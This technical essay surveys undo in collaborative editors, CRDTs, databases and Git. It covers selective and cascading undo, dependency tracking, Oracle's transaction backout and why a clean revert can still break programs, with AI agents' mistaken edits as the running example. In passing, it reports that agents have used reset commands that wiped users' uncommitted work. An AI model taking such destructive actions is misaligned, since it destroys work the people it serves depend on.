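A coding agent that reverts its work by hand has to reconstruct which lines it wrote. Editors that let several people type at once can avoid this because they log every insertion and deletion as it happens, along with its author. To undo an old edit, the software calculates a new edit that, applied to the current text, removes the old one and nothing else. Researchers have worked on how to calculate this since the early 1990s.

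### My last change or anyone's last change

An ordinary editor keeps its edits in a stack, and each undo removes the most recent one. Berlage (1994) pointed out in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* that this linear undo cannot remove an earlier command without also undoing every command after it.

Having to undo the latest edits first is a bigger problem in a group. *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (Prakash and Knister, 1994) gives an example in which Ann makes edits A1 and A2 and her colleagues make B1, B2 and B3, in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, B3. To undo A2, the stack must first undo her colleagues' B3 and B2. The software could then reapply them, but her colleagues would see their work vanish and return for no apparent reason. If B2 built on A2, reapplying it might also give the wrong result.

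One option is global undo, which removes the latest edit by anyone. Prakash and Knister built it into DistEdit, their toolkit for group text editors, and found that it often confused people. Users rarely know what the latest edit was, and it may be on a page they aren't looking at. There may not be a single latest edit, since two people can type at the same moment and their computers can log the edits in different orders. Global undo did help when the group wanted to return to a known earlier state, and when everyone was watching the same part of the document and taking turns.

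Local undo removes the user's own latest edit. According to williamstein (2016), a developer of SageMathCloud, an online service for shared code and notebooks, pressing Ctrl+Z in SageMathCloud used to undo a colleague's typing if the colleague had typed last. He replaced this with a local undo that covers only the user's own changes in that session.

Local undo, which targets the user's own last change, is now normal in collaborative software. In *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, Stewen and Kleppmann (2024) tested Google Sheets, Google Slides, Excel Online, PowerPoint Online, Figma and Miro, and found it in all except Miro. However, local undo can still erase other people's work. When two people had changed the same cell or the colour of the same shape, the first person's undo returned it to its state before their own change, which also erased the second person's change.

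Suppose the agent changes the lamp's price from 100 to 120, the buyer enters 110 in the same cell, and then the agent presses undo.

| Kind of undo | Price afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 120 | The buyer's price goes and the mistake returns |
| Local, as in Google Sheets and Excel Online | 100 | Both changes go |
| Blocked, as in Miro | 110 | The software refuses because someone else wrote last |
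| Selective | 110 | Only the agent's change goes |

Local undo loses the buyer's correction, just as restoring a saved row over it does. Stewen and Kleppmann still think it is the most predictable choice for people, who know their own edits but may not have noticed anyone else's. They also point out that a redo brings back the buyer's 110. That helps only if whoever pressed undo notices that the cell is wrong.

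Prakash and Knister define the correct result of selective undo as the document that would exist if the chosen edit had never been made but all the others had.

### Finding where the text has moved

The first obstacle is that later edits can shift the position of earlier ones. Suppose a document contains "the cat". An agent inserts "black " at position 4, counting from 0, and then a person inserts "See " at position 0. The text now reads "See the black cat".

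The inverse of the agent's edit is to delete six characters at position 4. Doing that now would remove "the bl" and leave "See ack cat", because the person's later insertion moved the agent's text four positions to the right. Starting the deletion at position 8 instead leaves "See the cat".

In general, suppose the undo has to delete n characters starting at position p, and someone has since inserted m characters at position q:

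- If q is at or before p, the deletion starts at p + m.
- If q is at or after p + n, nothing changes.
- If q lies between the two, the deletion splits into two parts, one on each side of the new text.

Skipping the third rule can produce an error that is hard to spot. Suppose the agent inserts "very black " into "the cat", and a person then adds "shiny " in the middle, giving "the very shiny black cat". The agent inserted eleven characters at position 4, so an undo that deletes eleven characters there leaves "the black cat". The phrase reads normally, but the person's word is gone and one of the agent's remains.

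Prakash and Knister turned this into a general method. The designer of an editor supplies three functions. The first gives the inverse of any edit. The second rewrites two neighbouring edits in the log so that they can happen in the opposite order with the same result. The third reports a conflict when no such rewriting exists. To undo an edit, the software swaps it with each later edit in turn until it is last in the log, then applies its inverse to the current text. If the edit conflicts with a later one that nobody has undone, the software refuses to undo it.

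At about the same time, other researchers independently proposed the simpler method of running the inverse directly whenever the software could execute it. Prakash and Knister show how this can go wrong. Suppose a circle has radius 6. One person doubles the radius to 12, and another then sets it to 4. Undoing the doubling directly halves the radius to 2, a size the circle has never had. In Prakash and Knister's method, two edits to the same circle conflict, so the software refuses to undo the first one alone. It would also refuse in the lamp example, leaving the price at 110.

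It took several attempts to define a conflict in DistEdit. At first DistEdit treated edits to neighbouring characters as conflicting. If Ann deleted a passage one character at a time and Bob then typed next to the gap, Ann could not undo any of her deletions, because the last one conflicted with Bob's typing and each earlier one conflicted with the next. Users saw no reason for the system to refuse these undos.

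Prakash and Knister then relaxed the rule, but undo sometimes produced the wrong text. After two deletions had turned "abcd" into "ad", undoing both could produce "acbd". When they changed how the software ordered two edits at the same position, the error appeared instead when the user undid the deletions in the opposite order. They fixed this by recording a locator with each edit, which marks the exact point between characters where the edit took place. Two locators can share a position and still have a fixed order.

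### Treating an undo as an old edit

Many group editors already rewrite positions for a different reason. Each user's computer keeps its own copy of the document, applies the user's typing at once and sends it to the others, so an edit can reach a copy that has changed in the meantime. *Operational transformation* rewrites the arriving edit to allow for edits its author had not seen. *Practical Intro to Operational Transformation* gives a small example. The document contains only "x". One user inserts "a" in front of it while another, who hasn't seen the "a", deletes position 0. The first user's computer has to change that to a deletion at position 1, or it will delete the "a" instead of the "x".

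Sun (2002), in *Undo as concurrent inverse in group editors*, applied the same machinery to undo. The software treats the inverse as though someone had issued it immediately after the original edit, without having seen anything later, and transforms it past everything that has happened since. Write T(a, b) for edit a rewritten to apply after edit b. If the original edit is o, its inverse is ō and the later edits are b₁ to bₙ, the undo is

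T(… T(T(ō, b₁), b₂) …, bₙ).

In the cat example, ō deletes six characters at position 4 and b₁ inserts "See " at position 0, so T(ō, b₁) deletes six characters at position 8. The formula applies to an edit of any age by any author.

Ferrié, Vidot and Cart (2004), in *Concurrent Undo Operations in Collaborative Environments Using Operational Transformation*, set out what T has to satisfy:

1. For two simultaneous edits, a followed by T(b, a) must give the same text as b followed by T(a, b).
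2. Transforming a third edit past two simultaneous ones must give the same result whichever of the two comes first.
3. An edit together with its undo must have no influence on how any other edit is transformed.
4. Transforming an inverse past later edits must give the inverse of the original edit as it would look if it had come last.

The first two conditions let copies that receive edits in different orders end up the same, and some systems avoid needing the second by putting all edits in a single order. The other two concern undo. Ferrié and colleagues note that the fourth is hard to check in practice, because any number of edits may lie between an edit and its undo.

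Undoing a deletion breaks these conditions most easily. Take a document that contains only "b". Ann deletes it while Bob, who hasn't yet received her edit, types "a" after the "b". After the edits sync, both copies read "a". Ann now undoes her deletion. The right result is "ba", because Bob put his letter after hers. But the inverse of her deletion inserts "b" at position 0, where Bob's "a" now is, and the positions don't show which letter came first. If the software settles ties alphabetically, as in an example by Ferrié and colleagues, both copies end up as "ab", which is wrong. The same thing can happen if Ann deletes and restores the "b" before Bob's letter reaches her, even though her two edits cancel out.

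Ferrié and colleagues solve this by making undo a separate kind of edit that refers back to the original. The software can then check the original to find where the letters were, which gives "ba" in the example. Even experts can get this wrong. According to their review of earlier work, undo commands in Sun's first version, from 2000, had no timestamps, so copies could diverge. Sun's 2002 version fixed this by adding steps for undo.

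Undoing a deletion is harder when someone else has since deleted the surrounding text. Suppose a note reads "The old red lamp is broken. Call Ann." An agent deletes "red ", and a person then deletes the whole first sentence. If someone undoes the agent's deletion, a position-based method runs the inverse correctly, but because the word's original sentence is gone, it puts the word in the nearest surviving place and produces "red Call Ann."

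### Giving every character an identity

*Conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs) are data structures whose copies end up the same once they have received the same changes, without a central computer to put the changes in order. In a CRDT text editor, every character has a permanent identifier that determines its place in the text. *On Consistency of Operational Transformation Approach* (2013) illustrates this with the misspelling "efecte", in which the first "e" has the identifier 3, the "f" has 6, and the last "e" has 10. One user inserts a second "f" with the identifier 4.5, which places it between 3 and 6. Another user deletes character 10. Both copies become "effect" whichever edit is applied first, because the edits use identifiers, which don't change when other characters are added or removed.

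Undo can then change whether characters are visible. To remove the agent's "black ", the software hides those six characters wherever they now are, so "See " doesn't affect the undo. To restore a deletion, it shows the characters again. In Ann and Bob's case, the "b" stayed in the sequence, hidden before the "a", so restoring it gives "ba" and the software doesn't have to choose an order. This requires keeping deleted text, or at least enough information to bring it back.

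A yes-or-no setting can't adequately record whether text is visible when several people can undo the same edit. Logoot-Undo, a CRDT for text that Weiss, Urso and Molli published in 2010, gives each element a counter. Stewen and Kleppmann explain that such counters start at 1, go down by one with each undo and up by one with each redo, and that the text is visible while the counter is above zero. *Scalable XML Collaborative Editing with Undo* (Martin, Urso and Weiss, 2010) extended undo of any user's edit to documents with nested elements and attributes.

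When two people undo the same edit at the same time, they usually both want it gone, so the result should be the same as if only one of them had undone it. *A Generic Undo Support for State-Based CRDTs* (Yu, Elvinger and Ignat, 2019) shows that earlier ways of counting can fail here. In a version of its example, an agent inserts a word. Ann undoes the insertion and then redoes it. Bob also undoes the insertion before he receives either of Ann's actions. Once all the messages arrive, the word has two undos and one redo.

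| Way of counting | Calculation | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Count all undos and redos, and treat an odd total as undone | 3, odd | Hidden |
| Compare the number of undos with the number of redos | 2 undos, 1 redo | Hidden |
| Keep the longest chain any user has built | 2, even | Visible |

Yu and colleagues argue for the last one. They call the length of the chain the undo length. It is 0 for an ordinary edit, 1 after an undo, 2 after a redo, and so on. An odd number means the edit is undone. When copies merge, the software keeps the larger number. Ann's and Bob's undos both have length 1, so they count as one undo. Ann's redo has length 2, so it overrides both.

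Every copy can apply this simple rule without contacting the others, but the rule also lets Ann override Bob's decision without having seen it. This could be a real problem with agents. If two people remove an agent's paragraph at about the same time, and the agent redoes its edit after seeing only one removal, the paragraph comes back for everyone, including the person whose removal the agent never saw. A designer might prefer that an agent's redo never override a person's undo, but the undo length doesn't record who made either change.

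Two deletions of the same text differ from two undos of the same edit. If Ann and Bob each delete a word and Ann undoes her deletion, Yu and colleagues say the word should stay hidden, as if only Bob had deleted it, until Bob undoes his too. They acknowledge that other researchers treat simultaneous deletions of the same character as one edit, which either person can undo. Both approaches work mathematically, so the choice depends on what people expect.

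Visibility also gives a better answer for the broken lamp example. *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor* (Yu, 2016) describes an extension to the Emacs text editor in which a deletion wraps around everything it covers, and a character appears only if no deletion still in force covers it. Undoing the agent's deletion of "red " therefore has no visible effect while the person's deletion of the sentence stands. If the person later restores the sentence, it includes "red ".

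### Undo for a single value

A spreadsheet cell or a shape's colour is usually one value that each new entry replaces. Researchers call this a register. Stewen and Kleppmann built undo for a register that keeps every value that people write at the same time, and they wanted it to behave like the local undo in mainstream products.

They argue that visibility counters suit this badly. Suppose Ann colours a black rectangle red, and then Bob colours it green. Ann's local undo should turn it black, so it has to hide Bob's change as well as her own. If Bob then presses undo, he expects red, the colour before his change, so his undo would have to redo the change Ann had just undone.

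One method keeps the whole history and adds a restore operation, which refers to an earlier edit and brings back whatever the register held just before it. Each user has a private stack of their own edits. Pressing undo creates a restore for the top edit on the stack, and pressing redo creates a restore for that undo.

They also show that simultaneous undos can leave several values in a register. In their example, a register holds 2. Ann sets it to 4 and Bob sets it to 3, each unaware of the other's edit. Bob then sees both values and replaces them with 5. Now Ann undoes her 4 while Bob undoes his 5. Ann's undo brings back 2, and Bob's brings back both 3 and 4. After the copies exchange messages, all of them hold 3, 4 and 2. Nothing has been lost, but someone still has to pick a value, and an agent that reads the register before then may take whichever value is listed first.

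The work is a prototype with 30 unit tests. The claim that its behaviour matches users' expectations is based on the product survey, not on experiments with people. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the software found the current value in under a millisecond even after 800 alternating undos and redos.

According to Stewen and Kleppmann, *The Only Undoable CRDTs are Counters* (Dolan, 2020) proves that if undo means returning the data structure itself to an earlier state, only CRDTs made entirely of counters can support it. Stewen and Kleppmann's own design avoids this limit by restoring the value that users see while its internal record only grows. An undo in such a system is therefore a new event in the history, which makes it easier to find out later who undid what.

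### Undoing everything an agent did

An agent's change, such as renaming a term throughout a document or rewriting a page, usually involves many edits, and a user wants to undo them together. Prakash and Knister's method can select edits by author, by part of the document or by period. Their example is returning one chapter to its state at 5 p.m. last Tuesday. A user could also undo everything five agents did since noon and keep a colleague's edits from the same afternoon.

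When only some of those edits conflict with later work, the designer has to choose between undoing the rest and undoing nothing. DistEdit undoes the ones it can, assuming that people would rather remove most of a complex change than none of it. That seems reasonable for prose. But if an agent has renamed a function in forty places and three of those edits conflict, undoing the other thirty-seven leaves a program that uses two names for the same function.

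The user also has to find the right edits to undo. Yu's Emacs extension shows the history beside the document and lets the user filter it by author, selected passage or the text involved. Filtering by author would list only an agent's edits if the agent writes under its own name and not its user's. Yu also tracks when one edit builds on another, since undoing a misspelled word should not leave its later correction behind.

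Few people can use selective undo. In 2016 Yu wrote that collaborative editors still offered no practical support for it after nearly three decades of research, and that Google Drive let users undo only their own edits in reverse order. The mainstream products that Stewen and Kleppmann tested in 2024 still undid a user's own edits in reverse order. Yjs, a widely used CRDT library, can filter undo by the origin of a change, which could help separate an agent's edits from a person's, but in Stewen and Kleppmann's tests a change to the same value from another origin blocked the undo.

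### Copies that agree on a bad sentence

If their conditions hold, these methods guarantee that all copies end up the same (convergence), and the text-based ones also preserve the characters other people typed. They don't guarantee that the result makes sense.

Suppose a page says "Delivery takes two weeks." An agent replaces the sentence with "We deliver within ten days," and a person then adds "usually" before "deliver". Undoing the agent's edit hides its sentence and restores the old one, but the person's "usually" is part of neither, so it remains as a stray word beside "Delivery takes two weeks." This happens even though every copy of the page matches and the undo has kept the person's word. Recording the agent's change as a few altered words instead of a whole new sentence would leave fewer fragments, but agents often replace entire passages.

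Yu, Oster and Ignat (2017), in *Handling Disturbance and Awareness of Concurrent Updates in a Collaborative Editor*, warn that bringing in a colleague's half-finished edits can stop a program from compiling. Their editor lets a user work on a passage undisturbed, then preview others' changes to it and accept or reject each one. Rejecting a change undoes it. In their example, three programmers edit one short function. One finds his colleagues' changes compatible with his own and accepts them all, but he still has to finish the function by hand.

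Software can prevent such damage by refusing more undos, but then it needs a rule for when to refuse. Prakash and Knister consider a case where one person writes a new abstract for a paper and another person reads it and changes a passage elsewhere because of it. They let the first person undo the abstract, since that person could also delete it by hand. This follows a principle from *Giving undo attention* (Abowd and Dix, 1992) that software shouldn't block an undo the user could achieve by ordinary editing. The passage that relied on the abstract stays as it is.

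## Which later changes depend on the one being undone, and what can be done with them?

Software has to find dependent changes before it can treat them differently from other changes. Prakash and Knister's editor had no record that one passage relied on the abstract, because it logged insertions and deletions but not what people had read.

### How a later change depends on an earlier one

The most obvious dependency is a read, like Agent B's reading of the wrong price before it wrote the quote.

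A later change can also overwrite the earlier one, as the buyer's 110 did to the agent's 120.

Other changes depend on an earlier one because of a rule. Suppose an agent adds a customer to a database by mistake, and a colleague then enters an order for that customer. Many databases enforce a foreign key constraint, which here requires every order to refer to an existing customer. Removing the customer would break this rule unless the order is removed too.

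Rules can also stop someone from undoing a deletion. In an example from Oracle's developer guide, a faulty transaction deletes an employee, Mike, whose number is 111. Another transaction then gives 111 to a new employee, Tom. Two employees can't share a number, so Mike's record can't be restored while Tom has 111. This can happen even if whoever hired Tom had never heard of Mike.

An agent's change can depend on something being absent. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) describes an agent that searches a program for uses of an obsolete setting, finds none and deletes the setting's definition. Meanwhile, a second agent sees the definition and adds a use of it. The two edits are in different files and merge without a conflict, but the merged program is broken. The deletion depended on an empty search result, so a log meant to capture dependencies has to include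 searches that found nothing.

### Searching forward through the log

Suppose the log lists what each change read and wrote, and for every read, which earlier change produced the value. A short procedure then collects everything that rests on a mistake:

1. Mark the mistaken change.
2. Go to the next change in the log. If it read a value that a marked change wrote, mark it as well.
3. Repeat the second step until the log ends.

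One pass is enough, because nobody can read a value before someone has written it. On the price sheet, the search gives this result:

| Change | Read | Wrote | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent A changes the price | nothing | unit price | yes, as the mistake |
| 2. The person corrects the name | product name | product name | no |
| 3. Agent B writes the quote | unit price, from change 1 | quote | yes |
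| 4. The person enters the date | nothing | delivery date | no |
| 5. Agent B emails the quote | quote, from change 3 | message to the customer | yes |

The email is marked even though Agent B didn't look at the price again before sending it. In a shared workspace, an action can depend on several earlier ones. A monthly total may draw on twenty quotes, and one wrong quote is enough to mark it. *Cascading undo control* (Vratislav, 2008), a thesis on how to display cascades to users, treats such dependencies as a tree in which each action has a single parent, which is too simple for a shared workspace.

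The log has to record which version each read returned, because a later change doesn't always depend on an earlier one. If Agent B reads the price at 10:00, Agent A mistakenly changes it at 10:10, and Agent B writes its quote at 10:20 using the price it read, the quote is still right.

The same pass can note overwrites and rule-based links, but it should mark them separately. A quote based on a wrong price is probably wrong too, but typing 110 over that price doesn't make 110 wrong, and it usually leaves the undo nothing to do in that cell.

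### False and missed dependencies

The accuracy of the search depends on the log. Suppose an agent, instead of a person, had loaded the whole sheet into its context, then corrected the product name and entered the delivery date. A log of every read would record that both edits came after a read of the wrong price, so the search would mark all four later changes. A cascade would then remove as much from the sheet as restoring the snapshot did. Such a log would also link a value that an agent read in its first minute to everything the agent has written since.

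A log of writes alone has the opposite problem, since it would omit Agent B's quote. Even a log of every tool call would omit what people do after reading the data. A warehouse manager who sees the price of 120 on a screen might decide the lamp is too expensive and cancel a delivery by phone. The software could record that it displayed the row, but it probably displayed forty other rows too, and it couldn't record the phone call.

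Whether false or missed dependencies matter more depends on what happens to the changes marked as dependent. If software deletes them automatically, a false dependency destroys good work. If it only lists them for someone to review, a false dependency takes a minute of the reviewer's time, and missed dependencies do more harm because nobody looks at them.

### What current proposals can observe

Mraz and colleagues want the orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks to agents, to record each task's "footprint", meaning everything the task reads and writes in its own context, in the orchestrator and in outside systems. They argue that recording everything an agent observes through its tool calls and task inputs is a sound approximation, that is, it may include false dependencies but won't miss real ones. They leave open whether to track reads by file, by function or by some other unit. If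 the unit is a file, an agent that looks up the price of a chair will be recorded as depending on every change to the price of a lamp in the same file.

Their experiments show how easily a planner overlooks dependencies. One task was to remove an obsolete argument from Django, a framework for building websites, using a plan that a person had written. Agents that did the subtasks one after another made no errors. Running subtasks in parallel, in the order the plan required, cut the time by about 40% but broke dependencies that the plan didn't include. The researchers gave the failed plan back to the planning model to find the missing dependencies. The repaired plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as doing the subtasks one at a time. This was a single task with five runs per setting, and it tested coordination rather than undo. But an undo that relied on the original plan to find dependent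 changes would have missed the same dependencies.

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a stricter scheme. Trusted software stands between the agent and all its inputs and attaches a record to each value it passes on. Before the agent's change takes effect, a gate checks whether those inputs still hold. The prototype stopped every fault injected in a suite of 28 test histories and added 3.22 milliseconds on average. The scheme is meant to stop agents from acting on outdated information, but someone undoing a change could also use the records to find which later changes depended on it.

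The guarantee covers only the inputs that pass through the trusted software, and He and Yu acknowledge that the gate can't verify a dependency missing from its contract. A script could bypass the record by opening a file directly. A colleague could also bypass it by reading the price off the sheet and typing it into the agent's chat. The software would record the chat message but not its connection to the cell.

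Neither scheme can show whether the model used what it read. A price in the context may have determined the answer or had no effect on it, so the log gives only possible dependencies, which a person or another model has to judge. Some dependencies are not recorded. Cass and Fernandes, in *Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo*, describe a programmer who renames class X to Y and then creates a method called "addYListener". Undoing the rename should also change the method's name, but the connection may exist only in the programmer's mind.

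### Five ways to treat dependent changes

| Treatment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Refuse the undo | The mistake stays, and more work may come to depend on it |
| Remove the dependent changes too | Good work may disappear, including other people's |
| Leave them as they are | The data may contradict itself without anyone noticing |
| Ask someone | The mistake stays until a person with the authority to decide has read the list |
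| Recompute them | It takes time and money, and the new result may differ for unrelated reasons |

Cass and Fernandes give an example where leaving later changes alone and recomputing them produce different results. Someone types "hello", italicizes it, copies it and pastes the copy elsewhere. If the person then undoes the italics and the software leaves the later steps alone, the pasted copy stays italic. If the software instead reruns the later steps as though the italicizing had never happened, both words become plain. Researchers call this second behaviour the script model.

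The script model can fail when a later step makes no sense without the one removed. If a programmer creates a "Car" class and then adds a "fillTank" method to it, the method is meaningless without the class. Cass and Fernandes note that Berlage's selective undo would not let the user remove the class. They propose removing the method too, and continuing to remove steps until what remains is meaningful, while giving the user feedback and a way to override the result.

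Asking users to confirm an undo works best when the list of dependent changes is short. Vratislav wants users to see the dependencies before they confirm, and he designed history lists that highlight the whole cascade of a selected action. He also points out that a cascade may contain hundreds of actions. Few people would check that many, so users could easily start confirming long lists without reading them.

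Recomputing is harder with agents than with ordinary programs. Mraz and colleagues point out that running a task again makes the model generate a different output. They suggest logging every model output and tool result, so that a replay after a crash can reuse them up to the point of failure. To correct a wrong price, a replay could reuse the log only up to the step where Agent B read 120. From that step on, the agent has to redo the work, and it might word the quote differently or add a discount it didn't offer before.

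### Oracle's transaction backout

Oracle's database has offered most of these choices in a working product. Its `TRANSACTION_BACKOUT` procedure removes a chosen transaction while the database stays online, and it recognizes a later transaction as dependent in three cases:

- It changed a row that the earlier transaction had changed.
- It inserted a row with the same primary key, or unique identifier, as a row that the earlier transaction had deleted.
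- It changed a value in a column that a foreign key ties to a column the earlier transaction had changed.

Oracle's *DBMS_FLASHBACK* reference page defines four options for handling the dependent transactions that its `TRANSACTION_BACKOUT` procedure finds, which don't include transactions that only read the changed data. `NOCASCADE`, the default, raises an error and reports the first dependent transaction. `NOCASCADE_FORCE` undoes the chosen transaction and ignores its dependents. `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` undoes only the changes to rows without conflicts. `CASCADE` undoes the chosen transaction and its dependents, in reverse order of their commit times.

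Suppose the price sheet were an Oracle database, with the lamp's name, price and delivery date in one row of a product table and Agent B's quote in a separate table. Under Oracle's documented rules, the name correction and the date entry would both depend on the price change, because they changed the same row. The quote would not, because Agent B only read that row. The forward search found the opposite, that the quote depends on the price change and the other two edits do not.

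| Option | Unit price | Product name | Delivery date | Quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `NOCASCADE` | 120 | corrected | entered | 240 |
| `NOCASCADE_FORCE` | 100 | corrected | entered | 240 |
| `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` | 120 | corrected | entered | 240 |
| `CASCADE` | 100 | wrong again | missing | 240 |

The cascade deletes two correct pieces of work and keeps the wrong quote. Forcing the undo gives the best result here, but that option ignores warnings. The guide's example of an undo statement for an update restores the row's old value without checking the current one. If a buyer had since entered 110, forcing the undo would presumably replace it with 100.

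The options also give different results for Mike and Tom. The faulty transaction that deleted Mike had also added a Finance department. By Oracle's definitions, the default would stop with an error, and forcing the undo would violate the rule against duplicate numbers. `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` would remove the Finance department but leave Mike deleted. `CASCADE` would bring Mike back by deleting Tom.

Oracle's procedure makes its changes and writes a report, which the user can review before committing the undo. Until then, it locks the affected rows and tables to prevent new dependencies, so colleagues who want to change those rows have to wait. The undo is itself a transaction, and backing it out restores the original changes.

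The feature has other limits that matter for agents. It can't back out a transaction that changed a table's structure or used certain types for large data, including long text. Tracking foreign key dependencies requires extra logging, and Oracle warns that this might not be worth the loss in performance for a database with very many foreign key constraints. Without that logging, the feature loses one of its three ways of finding dependents.

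### What users expect

There is some evidence that people want undo to follow dependencies. *An empirical evaluation of undo mechanisms* (Cass, Fernandes and Polidore, 2006) compared ordinary linear undo, the script model and cascading undo. Participants asked to perform an undo without guidance tended towards a method that used the dependencies between actions. They also preferred cascading undo's use of dependencies to both alternatives.

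The researchers limit the finding to the application they studied. The study tested which kind of undo matches a user's expectations, and those may change when the cascade removes a colleague's work. Vratislav gives the example of removing a table's cells along with the table, which is hardly controversial when the same person made both. If someone else spent an afternoon filling in the cells, both people might want to keep them.

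Some research tools leave more of the decision to programmers. *Visualization of fine-grained code change history* describes Azurite, an add-on for the Eclipse code editor that displays past edits on a timeline and lets the programmer undo selected ones. Yoon and Myers (2015) also address selective undo in *Supporting Selective Undo in a Code Editor*. *Micro-Versioning Tool to Support Experimentation* describes a later tool that filters out inappropriate candidates and suggests a limited list of edits to undo or restore. Its developers tested its usability with five participants, which can reveal confusing features but can't establish what programmers in general want to happen to dependent code.

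### When a cascade is worth it

A cascade is clearly right when the dependent work is useless without the mistake, like the method without its class, or when someone can easily redo it, as Agent B can with the quote. In harder cases, the decision depends on how likely the mistake is to have spoiled the later change and how much harm losing that change would do.

Let p be the probability that the dependent change is wrong, w the cost of leaving it wrong, r the cost of redoing it, and a the cost of having someone check it. Leaving it costs p × w on average. Removing and redoing it costs r. Checking first costs a + p × r, because only a wrong result needs redoing. Two cases with invented costs in dollars show how the best choice changes:

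| Dependent change | p | w | r | a | Leave it | Remove and redo | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B's quote | 1 | 40 | 0.10 | 5 | 40 | 0.10 | 5.10 |
| An accountant's report that may have used the price | 0.1 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 11 |

The quote should be removed at once, but removing the accountant's report would cost three times as much as ignoring the problem. This calculation assumes the work can be redone and leaves out the annoyance of someone who loses work because of an agent's mistake.

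Long cascades can remove many correct changes. If every affected change feeds three others, a four-step cascade removes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 changes. If each link has a 50% chance of passing the error on, only about 12 of those changes are wrong on average. Since later steps contain more changes, each less likely to be wrong, software could reasonably remove the nearest dependents and only flag the distant ones.

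A dependent record may also need a new link instead of deletion. In an example on Oracle's reference page, an employee called Scott retires and someone deletes his record. A rule in the table deletes everyone who reports to a deleted manager, so five people who still work there are deleted too. The repair restores all five and reassigns Scott's three direct reports to his manager. Similarly, if an agent creates a duplicate customer record by mistake and an order is attached to it, the order could be moved to the original customer before the duplicate is deleted, so that the sale isn't lost.

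## Why do reverts conflict, and why can a clean revert still break things?

Oracle compares rows to decide which later changes depend on a mistake, while Git compares lines of text. `git revert` undoes one old commit by adding a new commit that cancels it. The old commit stays in the history, and Git keeps the later commits.

### How Git undoes an old commit

A revert is a three-way merge, which combines two versions of a file by comparing each with a common base. *How git cherry-pick and revert use 3-way merge* (Evans, 2023) gives an example in which one version of a short function has a new function name and the other has a new value inside it. The two versions alone don't show which lines are new. The base shows that each version changed a different line, so the merge keeps both changes.

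Git reverts a commit with a three-way merge that uses the unwanted commit as the base. One side of the merge is the current state, and the other is the commit's parent, the version just before it. Going from the base to the parent reverses the unwanted change, and the merge combines that reversal with everything that has changed since the commit. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, has an undo feature that works similarly.

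For each line, the outcome depends on which versions match:

- If the present line matches the base, nobody has touched it since the commit, and Git takes the parent's line.
- If the parent's line matches the base, the commit didn't change it, and Git keeps the present line.
- If the present line matches the parent's, someone has already undone the change by hand, and Git leaves it.
- If all three differ, Git reports a conflict.

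Suppose a price file has ten lines, one per product. An agent changes the lamp's price on line 5 from 100 to 120 and commits. A person then corrects a misspelled chair on line 9. Reverting the agent's commit works cleanly:

| Line | Base (agent's commit) | Present | Parent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp, 120 | lamp, 120 | lamp, 100 | lamp, 100 |
| 9 | chiar, 45 | chair, 45 | chiar, 45 | chair, 45 |
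| The other eight | same | same | same | same |

Now suppose the person had also renamed the lamp:

| Line | Base (agent's commit) | Present | Parent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp, 120 | desk lamp, 120 | lamp, 100 | conflict |

Anyone reading the row can see that it should be "desk lamp, 100", but Git compares whole lines, so it writes both versions into the file for someone to resolve. It would also report a conflict if the person had changed only line 4 or line 6, because it treats changes to neighbouring lines as overlapping.

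A conflict may take somebody a few minutes to resolve, but the person's edit survives. Git also won't revert over uncommitted edits in the same files, unlike the reset commands that agents have used to wipe users' work.

### When the revert is clean and the program is broken

Suppose an agent adds a sales tax function to one file, and a second agent then writes an invoice page in another file that calls it. Someone later decides that the tax function was a mistake and reverts the first agent's commit. Nobody has edited the tax file since that commit, so Git removes the function without reporting a conflict, and the invoice page now calls a function that doesn't exist.

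If the program's language checks all the code before running it, the next build fails and somebody notices. In a language like Python, the program may start normally and fail only when a customer opens an invoice.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish three layers of conflict. A textual conflict is one that Git reports. In a build conflict, the text merges but the program doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but the combined changes make it behave wrongly.

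Semantic conflicts are the hardest to notice. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives the example of a text-cleaning method that normalizes spaces twice. Two developers notice the redundancy, and each deletes a different call. Either deletion is harmless alone, but the merged program no longer normalizes spaces, even though it still builds and runs.

A revert can apply without conflicts and still break the code. Suppose an agent adds a call that normalizes spaces, and a person then deletes an older call elsewhere because it has become redundant. Reverting the agent's commit removes the only call left, so spaces are no longer normalized.

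Git can also put lines in the wrong place without reporting a conflict. Pijul's *Introduction*, the manual of a rival version-control system, describes a file with two lines, A and B. Alice adds three lines above them, so her file reads A, B, G, A, B. Bob adds X between the original A and B. X belongs between the last two lines of the merged file, but Git puts it between the first two, because it compares only finished versions, and these don't show which A is the original. Reverts use the same kind of merge, so they carry the same risk in files with many repeated lines.

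Tools that look for semantic conflicts can miss some of them. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* proposes SAM, a merge tool that generates small tests to capture part of what each change does, then runs them on the merged program. In the example with the spaces, a test fails on the merged version. *Automated Regression Unit Test Generation for Program Merges* (2020) describes two branches that change different methods. Text-based tools merge them successfully, and SafeMerge, a tool for verifying merges, doesn't report the semantic conflict.

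Asking another model to review the merged code may not help much either. Lyu and colleagues argue that such reviews typically fail because the reviewer has to infer each agent's intent from that code alone.

### How often agents' changes conflict

Two studies from 2026 measured textual conflicts in agents' pull requests, which are proposals to merge a branch (a separate line of commits) into a project. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) merged each pull request with its target branch. Xu and colleagues merged pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time with each other.

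| Study | Sample | Textual conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | 107,026 pull requests that nobody had merged | 27.67% |
| Xu and colleagues, same agent product | 601 pairs, one per repository | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, different agent products | 115 pairs, one per repository | 41.7% |

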